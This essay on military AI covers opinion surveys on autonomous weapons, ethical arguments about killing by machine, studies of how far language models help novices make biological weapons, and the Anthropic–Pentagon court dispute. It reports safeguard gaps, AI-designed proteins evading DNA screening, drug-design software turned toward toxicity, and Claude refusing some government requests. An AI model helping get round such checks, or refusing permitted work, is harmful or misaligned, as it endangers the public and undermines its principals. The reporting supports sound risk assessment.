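That agreement leaves out everyone who refused to judge. Of every 100 people who read about the drone, only a little over 40 were both willing to judge it and thought it should launch. Those who did judge it may also have been unusually ready to see machines as decision-makers, which would make them a poor match for the people who read about the pilot. A participant could also say that the drone should launch while believing that nobody should have given a drone that choice.

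Blame depended more on who decided. Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but the decision made much less difference to how they blamed the machines. The researchers think people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that supports him if he launches but not if he cancels, and that they less readily see a machine this way. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, add that people can excuse the pilot by imagining what he went through, but cannot imagine a machine's experience. They conclude that machines will have to explain their decisions if people are to accept them. However, a machine could give a persuasive explanation for a bad decision.

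*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book about dozens of American experiments, reports that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do, but judge humans by both the harm and the intention. Lack of intent therefore does much more to excuse a pilot who kills a child by accident than a machine that does the same.

### Opinion in nine countries

A far larger survey asked which military uses of AI people would accept. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, questioned 9,000 internet users, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses were non-lethal and three were lethal. Within each set, the AI first analysed information, then gave advice during combat, and finally acted by itself. These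 are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| What the AI does | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
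| Suggests attacks during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and gave the autonomous weapon the lowest rating. Autonomy seems to trouble people mainly in lethal uses. In the four countries above, ratings fell by at most 0.23 points from the evacuation advice to the jamming drones, but by 0.28 to 0.65 points from the suggested attacks to the autonomous weapon. This comparison is rough, because the task changes with the degree of autonomy. Respondents also did not rate a soldier doing the same job.

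Even the autonomous weapon scored above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except the United Kingdom. The gap in support between non-lethal and lethal uses was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan, where support was higher in general. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support. People's view of AI in general was a much better predictor. Those who thought AI was good for society were more willing to accept the autonomous weapon, and this belief predicted their ratings about four times as strongly as moral opposition to lethal autonomy did. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were also more favourable to military AI.

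The answers depend heavily on the wording. When the survey also asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, average agreement in the same four countries was between 6.12 and 6.17 out of 7. Taken literally, that principle rules out the weapon that the same groups rated at around 4. The weapon question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which could mean empty tanks, and did not mention death. Between 23 and 33 percent of people in these countries gave the weapon no rating, so many may not have had a settled opinion. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have much more direct experience of such weapons.

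Surveys can show what people believe, but not whether they are right. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. In 2015, Pew found that 56 percent thought it had been justified, although whether it was justified had not changed since 1945.

*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) starts from a similar puzzle. The public seems to consider French drone strikes in Africa more legitimate than American ones, although both countries use the same type of drone against the same threat, with the same results, including civilian deaths. People may have noticed a difference that matters, or they may just trust France more. Researchers can use an experiment to learn which facts change people's minds, but they need an argument to show whether people are right to be swayed by them.

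### A human decision behind each death

The philosopher Peter Asaro made one such argument in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012). He holds that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to an automatic process, and he draws on due process in law. Lawmakers write rules for people to interpret, so an accused person can argue that a rule does not fit his case, and a judge may agree. A machine can apply the rule, but it cannot understand why someone thinks the rule should not apply to him.

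This argument suits police work, or a list of names like Lavender's, where there is time to look for evidence in a person's favour. It suits a battlefield much less well, because soldiers in a trench have no chance to question the rules before an artillery crew shells them, and few people think the crew owes them a hearing.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a more modest position in a 2013 report that urged states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots. He wanted a human being to decide to use lethal force and to bear the moral weight of each death. He argued that leaving the decision to a machine rules out deliberation even when there is time for it. A soldier who deliberates may decide not to shoot, as Orwell did when he saw the man holding up his trousers. Heyns also thought that machines should not have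 power over life and death because they lack morality and mortality.

An artillery crew deliberates about a point on a map, without knowing what any particular man in the trench is doing. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also deliberates, about an area, a length of time and a description of the target. If the crew's decision shows enough respect for the men in the trench, it is hard to see why the commander's does not.

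### Respect for an enemy

Sparrow tried to address this difficulty in 2016. He starts from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972), which argues that even in war, whatever we deliberately do to a person must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier who shoots a man for firing at him is responding to something the man is doing, but a soldier who kills the man's children to break his will is not responding to anything they have done. Sparrow calls the first soldier's connection to his target an interpersonal relationship and says that the rules of war depend on it. An autonomous weapon seems to break this connection, because nobody decides whether this particular person should live or die.

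Sparrow raises the main objection himself. If the robot is not a moral agent, it is a tool, and the relationship is between the victim and the officer who sends the robot. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a distant set of coordinates is very unlikely to know whom it will kill. When a soldier lays a mine, the victim has not even been determined. If using these weapons is compatible with respect for the victim, using an autonomous weapon should be too. Sparrow accepts that at least some of the weapons under development in 2016 were probably just tools in this sense.

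Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation or as inhumane treatment of a prisoner. Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of human life, and that this shared understanding is enough to make the act disrespectful and to justify a ban.

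This lets him answer people who say that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a helicopter crew, a drone pilot or a machine fires it. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon uses the whole machine to kill, rather than firing the missile herself, and a means of killing can be insulting even if the death it causes is no different.

In *A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) argue that the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory and cannot support a moral difference, because Sparrow's complaints apply just as well to weapons that armies already use. In later work with Michael Skerker, they add that other weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, while autonomous weapons need not be. Sparrow's example of mutilating a corpse is a good reply to that last point, because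 a corpse cannot suffer. But people who mutilate corpses usually mean to show contempt, and an officer who chooses a robot because it is more likely to spare the wounded does not.

The appeal to convention also depends on what people think. Sparrow cited a survey that found high levels of hostility to such weapons. The answers to the nine-country survey's question about life and death support him, but its ratings of the weapon do not. If people grow used to armed machines, as they have to other kinds of AI, his argument will lose its force, even though nothing about the machines or their victims will have changed. It is also unclear whose customs count when the two sides in a war disagree. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer".

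### What soldiers owe each other

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a firmer basis. They first consider the idea that soldiers must kill for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do because it has no reasons of its own. But it cannot kill for the wrong reasons either, so this idea would favour machines if most soldiers killed out of hatred.

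Skerker and colleagues base their own argument on what enemies owe each other. On a traditional view of war, soldiers on both sides may kill one another as long as they follow the rules. Skerker and colleagues explain this as an exchange. Everyone normally has a right not to be attacked. A soldier gives up that right, but only towards enemy soldiers, who give up the same right towards him. Each can then defend his own country without wronging the other. The exchange is a model of what the role of a soldier involves, not an agreement that anyone signs.

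A person can give up a right in this way only to someone who is able to have duties in return. Skerker and colleagues think that having duties requires understanding how much another person's life matters to that person, and that nobody can understand this without a life of their own to value and lose. Even a machine that followed every rule of war might not grasp that these are moral rules, unlike rules for matching shirts and ties. Enemy soldiers have therefore given the machine no permission to attack them.

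The officer who sends the machine cannot pass her own permission on to it, just as a client who shows her accountant her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm. However well the machine aims, an officer who lets it choose targets breaks the agreement between soldiers and wrongs everyone it attacks.

This doesn't rule out artillery, because a gun doesn't choose its targets and the crew is still using its own permission. A submarine officer who launches a missile at people he will never see can still understand the gravity of what he is doing, and he knows the enemy could do the same to him.

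But the argument covers few machines. Skerker and colleagues accept that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a tool its user kills with. They object to a highly sophisticated machine that chooses targets for itself without being a moral agent, similar to the imaginary aircraft in Sparrow's 2007 argument about blame. A sentry gun that fires at anything that moves is presumably too simple for their objection to apply.

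The argument also implies that an army can wrong its enemies through its choice of soldiers. Skerker and colleagues accept this, and give the examples of armies of trained dogs, children or sadistic killers. But most large armies probably include a few men who cannot see why an enemy's life matters. By this reasoning, such a man wrongs the enemy he shoots, which is hard to believe if the soldier beside him can follow the same lawful order and fire an identical bullet without wronging anyone.

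It is also not obvious that soldiers would exclude machines from the agreement. The agreement is imaginary, so its terms are those both sides would have reason to accept. If machines were better than people at noticing a surrender, soldiers on both sides would have a strong reason to allow them. Skerker and colleagues reply that nobody can waive a right in favour of a machine, whatever the benefits. But soldiers could waive it in favour of the enemy officer and let her use machines, just as the agreement apparently lets her use long-range missiles.

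Some philosophers reject the equality on which the argument rests. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argued that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong when they kill soldiers who are justly defending themselves. If he is right, a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has given up nothing to the invaders, and their riflemen wrong him just as their robots do. Skerker and colleagues say they don't need to settle this, because they mainly want to explain why so many people find these weapons grotesque. That weakens their case, since explaining why people have a feeling does not show that it is justified. One of the three admits that being killed by a robot seems no worse to him than being killed by a terrorist.

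### Whether a victim would prefer the machine

Jenkins and Purves's second reply to Sparrow is that sending a machine is compatible with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible but the machine would probably kill fewer civilians. For example, soldiers who attack a village might kill ten civilians by mistake, and a machine might kill four. If the commander sends the soldiers for the sake of the enemy fighters' dignity, six more civilians die, and they might reasonably ask why they had to die for that.

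Fighters might also prefer the more accurate attacker. Someone who means to surrender has reason to prefer whichever opponent is more likely to notice his raised hands. That preference would be evidence of how much the alleged insult matters to him, even though, as Sparrow said about civilians, a choice made under threat is not consent. If he would rather face a machine, it is odd to forbid the machine for the sake of his dignity.

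The evidence isn't conclusive, because people sometimes accept an insult to avoid something worse. A prisoner who chooses humiliating work over a beating is still humiliated. So being killed by a machine could offend someone's dignity even if he would have chosen the machine over a pilot. But a real gain in accuracy could then outweigh the offence.

### A reason that would spare artillery

Defenders of the argument from dignity need to find something wrong with autonomous weapons that is not equally wrong with artillery. It can't be distance, ignorance of the victim's identity, or the fact that nobody considers him as an individual, because artillery shares all three.

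A better candidate is that some autonomous weapons examine people one at a time. A shell kills whoever is where it lands, but a robot on a road selects which of the men who come along to kill, and no person makes that choice even if someone could have. This fits Heyns's concern about the missing moment of deliberation. The objection would apply to guns that search for people, but not to missiles that home in on warships or radars.

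However, this reason seems to favour cruder weapons. Suppose an army wants to keep enemy fighters off a road. It could shell everyone who uses the road, or send a robot that reliably spares anyone who raises his hands. If sorting people is what makes a weapon disrespectful, the robot is more disrespectful than the shells, even though only the robot gives people a chance to live.

Defenders can reply that the army has a third option, which is to have a person operate the same gun remotely. The operator can see what the robot sees and can spare someone for a reason nobody thought to program. If he is about as accurate as the software and the link to the gun is reliable, the army loses little by using him, and dignity is a good enough reason to do so. But dignity is no reason to choose a barrage over the robot if those are the only options. The hardest case is a machine that is clearly better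 than any available person at sparing people who should live. To justify forbidding that machine, defenders would have to show that having a human decide is worth the additional deaths, and none of these arguments shows that.

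## A laboratory trial with novices: whether machines make weapons easier to build

Every case so far began with a weapon that somebody had already made. The sixth claimed difference, access to weapons, is about whether AI helps people make them. People don't need AI to get a rifle where shops sell them. The worry is about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which few people can make, and armed drones, which many people can now make.

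To build a weapon, a person needs knowledge, practical skill, materials, equipment and usually some helpers. A language model supplies mainly the knowledge, so how much it helps depends on whether the person lacks knowledge. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory thought credible. They could not have built it, because they had no access to uranium or plutonium, which a language model could not have supplied.

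Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with an AI system than with other tools. The comparison matters because a determined person already has search engines, libraries and instructional videos.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, an American non-profit organisation. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

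The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless type that researchers use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The result surprised nearly everyone who had been asked to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

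| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helped. There were nine in all, so one more or one fewer in either group would have noticeably changed the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

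The researchers also combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. It estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 7 to 26. The model gives a probability of about 85 percent that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, it estimates a multiplier of only 1.32, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task, which gives almost 3, would overstate the effect.

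People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they learned to keep human cells alive about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a "positive trend". The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they sound, since anyone who reaches a late step in a task has normally passed the earlier ones.

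Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos can show careful hand technique that is hard to describe in words. The models also gave many wrong answers on the task that required the most exact design work, and a novice is unlikely to spot such errors. By the end, the AI users thought less of its help than they had in the second week. The group without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

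Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result when they tested novices on tasks done at a computer. The 57 novices answered hard biology questions or solved design problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

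Together, the two studies suggest that the models of 2025 were very good at supplying knowledge but rather bad at teaching hands-on skill. Active Site also gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed. A real attacker would have to find these, so a novice who succeeded in the trial would still have been far from having a weapon. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and study at home in the evenings, which the trial did not allow.

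Newer models may give more uplift, because they make fewer mistakes and people are getting used to asking them for help. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior researchers says that developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. He would like a new trial every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than the money. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Both figures are low, but most of these forecasters had just been badly wrong in their predictions for 2025.

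The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent when they learned how the novices had done. If a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely, they would put the chance at 0.7 percent, a little more than double their original estimate. The increase is presumably not larger because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

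### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

Most of the evidence about the models of 2026 comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

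Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 verdict is partly a precaution, because Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident either way. Anthropic decided against CB-2 because the model seldom produced new ideas, overestimated how well its plans would work, and made mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch. In June, Anthropic had called the same CB-2 verdict on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before, and said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources.

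The CB-1 verdict and the laboratory trial may seem to conflict because they rest on different tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects earlier studies with human participants. Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts in 2024, but a year later it reported that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold. The 2025 exercise tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, and nobody had to carry out the plan. Good plans are still a concern, particularly if the person using them already has the practical skill.

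Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 and brought in very few outside experts. Two of the three chemistry experts whose ratings it describes thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. The biologists' median score was 2. With so few experts, a different group could easily have produced a different average.

METR checked Anthropic's separate findings about automated AI research, but Anthropic has disclosed no comparable outside check of its CB-2 verdict. Such checks are possible, since SecureBio, an independent organisation, says it has tested several companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for biological risks before release. Until outsiders routinely test models this way with full access, the public has to trust a company that earns money by releasing the model.

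### What Aum Shinrikyo could do without AI

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a private group that tried to make such weapons without help from machines. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The group had land and buildings, and the police largely left it alone for several years.

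The cult's biological attacks, which began in 1990, apparently harmed nobody. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. His chemists, however, produced sarin, a nerve agent, and on 20 March 1995 cult members released it in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

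Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. His team interviewed important members, some of them on death row. Danzig thinks biology was harder for the cult than chemistry because it depends more on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. He says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," which the cult's virologist mostly lacked.

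Bleek blames the failure as much on the cult's bungling as on the difficulty of the task. A good language model might have pointed out some of the mistakes. But he also finds that the cult faced so many successive obstacles that overcoming the first would probably not have been enough. Most of the novices in Boston still failed, even though they could get advice at any time during the working day.

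A model would have taught Aum much less about the chemical attack, because the group already had trained chemists. A machine would make the greatest difference to a group with money and a building but no chemist. One eccentric cult is weak evidence for any general rule, as Bleek himself warns, and a more competent group might have succeeded at both kinds of attack.

### Controls on materials

Governments have long tried to control the materials and equipment needed to make weapons, because they cannot control the knowledge. Controls on nuclear material are the strongest. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, count and measure this material in civilian use to detect whether a state diverts any of it. No private group is known to have made or stolen enough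 for a bomb. AI might help a state that already has such plants, but it does little for anyone without them.

Chemicals are harder to control because many have ordinary uses in plastics, pesticides and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists poisons and the ingredients for making them, and its members must declare certain quantities and admit inspectors. A group of exporting countries also checks who is buying. Aum bought its ingredients through front companies before the convention took effect in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack.

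Lists have a weakness if a machine can propose poisons that nobody has listed. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set software for designing medicines to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and that it suggested 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They made none of the molecules, and the suggestions may be wrong or impossible to produce. The convention also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, which helps prosecutors but not suppliers who have only a list to check.

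For biology, the main checkpoint is the companies that make DNA to order. Many check the customer's identity and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, but this screening has been largely voluntary. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but did not cover privately funded buyers.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a test of this screening in *Science*. They used AI design tools to create more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, all on a computer, and ran them through the screening software. The software missed many of them because it looked for resemblance to known sequences. The researchers had told the software's makers and the American government long before publishing, and most of the makers improved their programs. Afterwards the programs caught, on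 average, about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

That is a good repair, though it leaves about 3 percent undetected and does nothing at a company that does not screen. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would be dangerous. The researchers also withheld some of their data from the public and set up a process for vetting scientists who ask to see it. Perhaps most encouragingly, people looking for the weakness found it and fixed most of it before anyone is known to have exploited it. They will have to keep looking for weaknesses as the design tools improve.

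### Laboratories run by robots

If a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back, a laboratory where robots do the work could help them more than a better chatbot. Some companies run "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a language model had planned more than 36,000 small experiments in such a laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

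The trial in Boston provides little evidence about this situation. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate does not cover AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. A customer of a cloud laboratory can do without manual skill or his own equipment, but he has to turn his aim into exact written instructions for the machines, which is the kind of task language models are good at.

A cloud laboratory also has an owner, who can check customers, review their orders and turn some away. An attacker who uses one must show his plans to a company and leave a record of them, so in that respect a cloud laboratory is safer than a garage full of second-hand equipment. This advantage depends on whether owners actually check, and whether they can recognise a harmful project that a customer has split among several laboratories. It disappears if a group can buy and run the robots itself, but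 for now that would take a lot of money and technical skill.

### Drones made from ordinary parts

None of these controls works well against armed drones. Hobby shops sell the frames, motors and cameras, and free software can fly the drone along a route. Governments still control explosives, but armed groups usually have some already.

Armed groups have used drones for years. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone belonging to Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and a few months later the group was regularly dropping grenades from small drones in Mosul. Hamas used drones against Israeli observation posts on 7 October 2023. Jihadist groups have since carried out dozens of drone attacks in Mali and Burkina Faso. In Colombia, a grenade from a rebel drone killed a ten-year-old boy in July 2024, and a year later a drone attack on a police helicopter killed at least 12 officers.

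As far as is known, people flew these drones or set their course in advance. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* depicts the next stage, in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. A salesman boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city, and unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, made the film with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

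Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who has written widely on autonomous weapons, replied that armies were already developing ways to jam or shoot down small drones and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would prevent terrorists from building crude versions. Russell and three colleagues answered that such weapons could still cause mass destruction, because an attacker can launch as many as he can afford.

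The war in Ukraine partly supports both sides. Soldiers there hang nets over roads to stop drones, much as Scharre suggested, but drones still kill many people. Covering a supply road is also much easier than covering every street, campus and election rally. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone crews had been hunting civilians in the Kherson region and had killed nearly 150. Human pilots flew those drones, so the cruelty in the film does not require autonomy.

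The salesman's claim about killing half a city is harder to believe. At $500 each, a common price for a small attack drone in Ukraine, $25 million would buy 50,000 drones. The attacker would also need 50,000 explosive charges, and would have to store the drones, charge their batteries and bring them within range unnoticed. A state could do that, but states already have other ways to kill that many people. For a small group, a few dozen drones aimed at particular people are a much more realistic danger, though no group is publicly known to have managed even that with drones that choose their own victims.

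### One expert and many copies

One argument is that dangerous knowledge is no worse in a machine than in a person. The facts are the same, and a human expert also has practical skill and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong. Universities train thousands of virologists, and hardly anyone proposes to stop them. If society can live with so many people having this knowledge, it may seem odd to fear a program that reproduces it less reliably.

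But very few people with a virologist's skill also want to kill a great many others, and much of the world's safety depends on that. A group without an expert has to recruit one, who might refuse or go to the police. Aum had its virologist because he happened to believe in Asahara. With a model, any number of groups can get advice at the same time without recruiting an expert.

The number of people who try to build a weapon can matter more than how much AI helps each of them. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon and each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.01. If AI raises everyone's chance by a factor of 1.4, the figure becomes 0.014. If easy access to AI also leads ten times as many people to try, it becomes 0.14. The Boston trial measured how much AI helped each person, but it could not have measured how many more people would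 try, because it paid its participants to take part.

Books can be copied too, and the internet has made copying them free. The trial accounted for this, since the group without AI also had internet access. The remaining difference is that a model can answer questions about the reader's own problem, which used to require a person.

Copying also gives defenders an advantage if the copies run on a company's own computers, because the company can refuse a request, close an account or correct every copy at once. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, an American radio station. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon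 filters off* reports that for eleven months the company's filters did not cover about 50,000 contractors who were helping to train its models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also cannot take the copies back.

The physical part of a weapon can't be copied like software. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an armed robot needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so one that escapes control can do only limited damage before its supplies run out. They compare such an escape to an industrial accident. Software that attacks computer networks has no such limit, and they think people who worry about killer robots have paid it too little attention.

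The same reasoning suggests that copying matters more for drones than for germs. A thousand novices, each with a copy of a biology model, would still lack skill and materials. Drone parts are on sale, and skilled pilots are one of the few things a group may still lack. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases from trucks in June 2025, it used 117 drones, and President Zelensky said that each had its own pilot. A terrorist group planning the same attack would have to find, train and trust more than a hundred people. If software could pick out the targets, the group could make 117 copies of it instead, but would still have to buy, arm and deliver the drones.

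## Anthropic and the Pentagon: obedience and refusal in armed machines

The last claimed difference is obedience. A soldier can refuse an order, but a machine will hold fire only if someone has built it to or has kept it out of that job. In 2026, American courts considered who may make that choice, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons.

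### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

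In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude more widely, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

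Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

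The two sides may not have disagreed about any actual mission. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. But American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would have left the Pentagon free to change its mind.

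### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims, by Mondaq's count. The law at issue in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that, once the military has a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

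On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on the other designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) names Judge Gregory Katsas as the author of the majority opinion, though accounts of the case differ about which judge held which view. Neomi Rao joined him, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Henderson argued that "manipulate" should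 cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because the words around it describe such acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful terms the government dislikes.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the military's version of Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Lin's order describes one refusal in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model.

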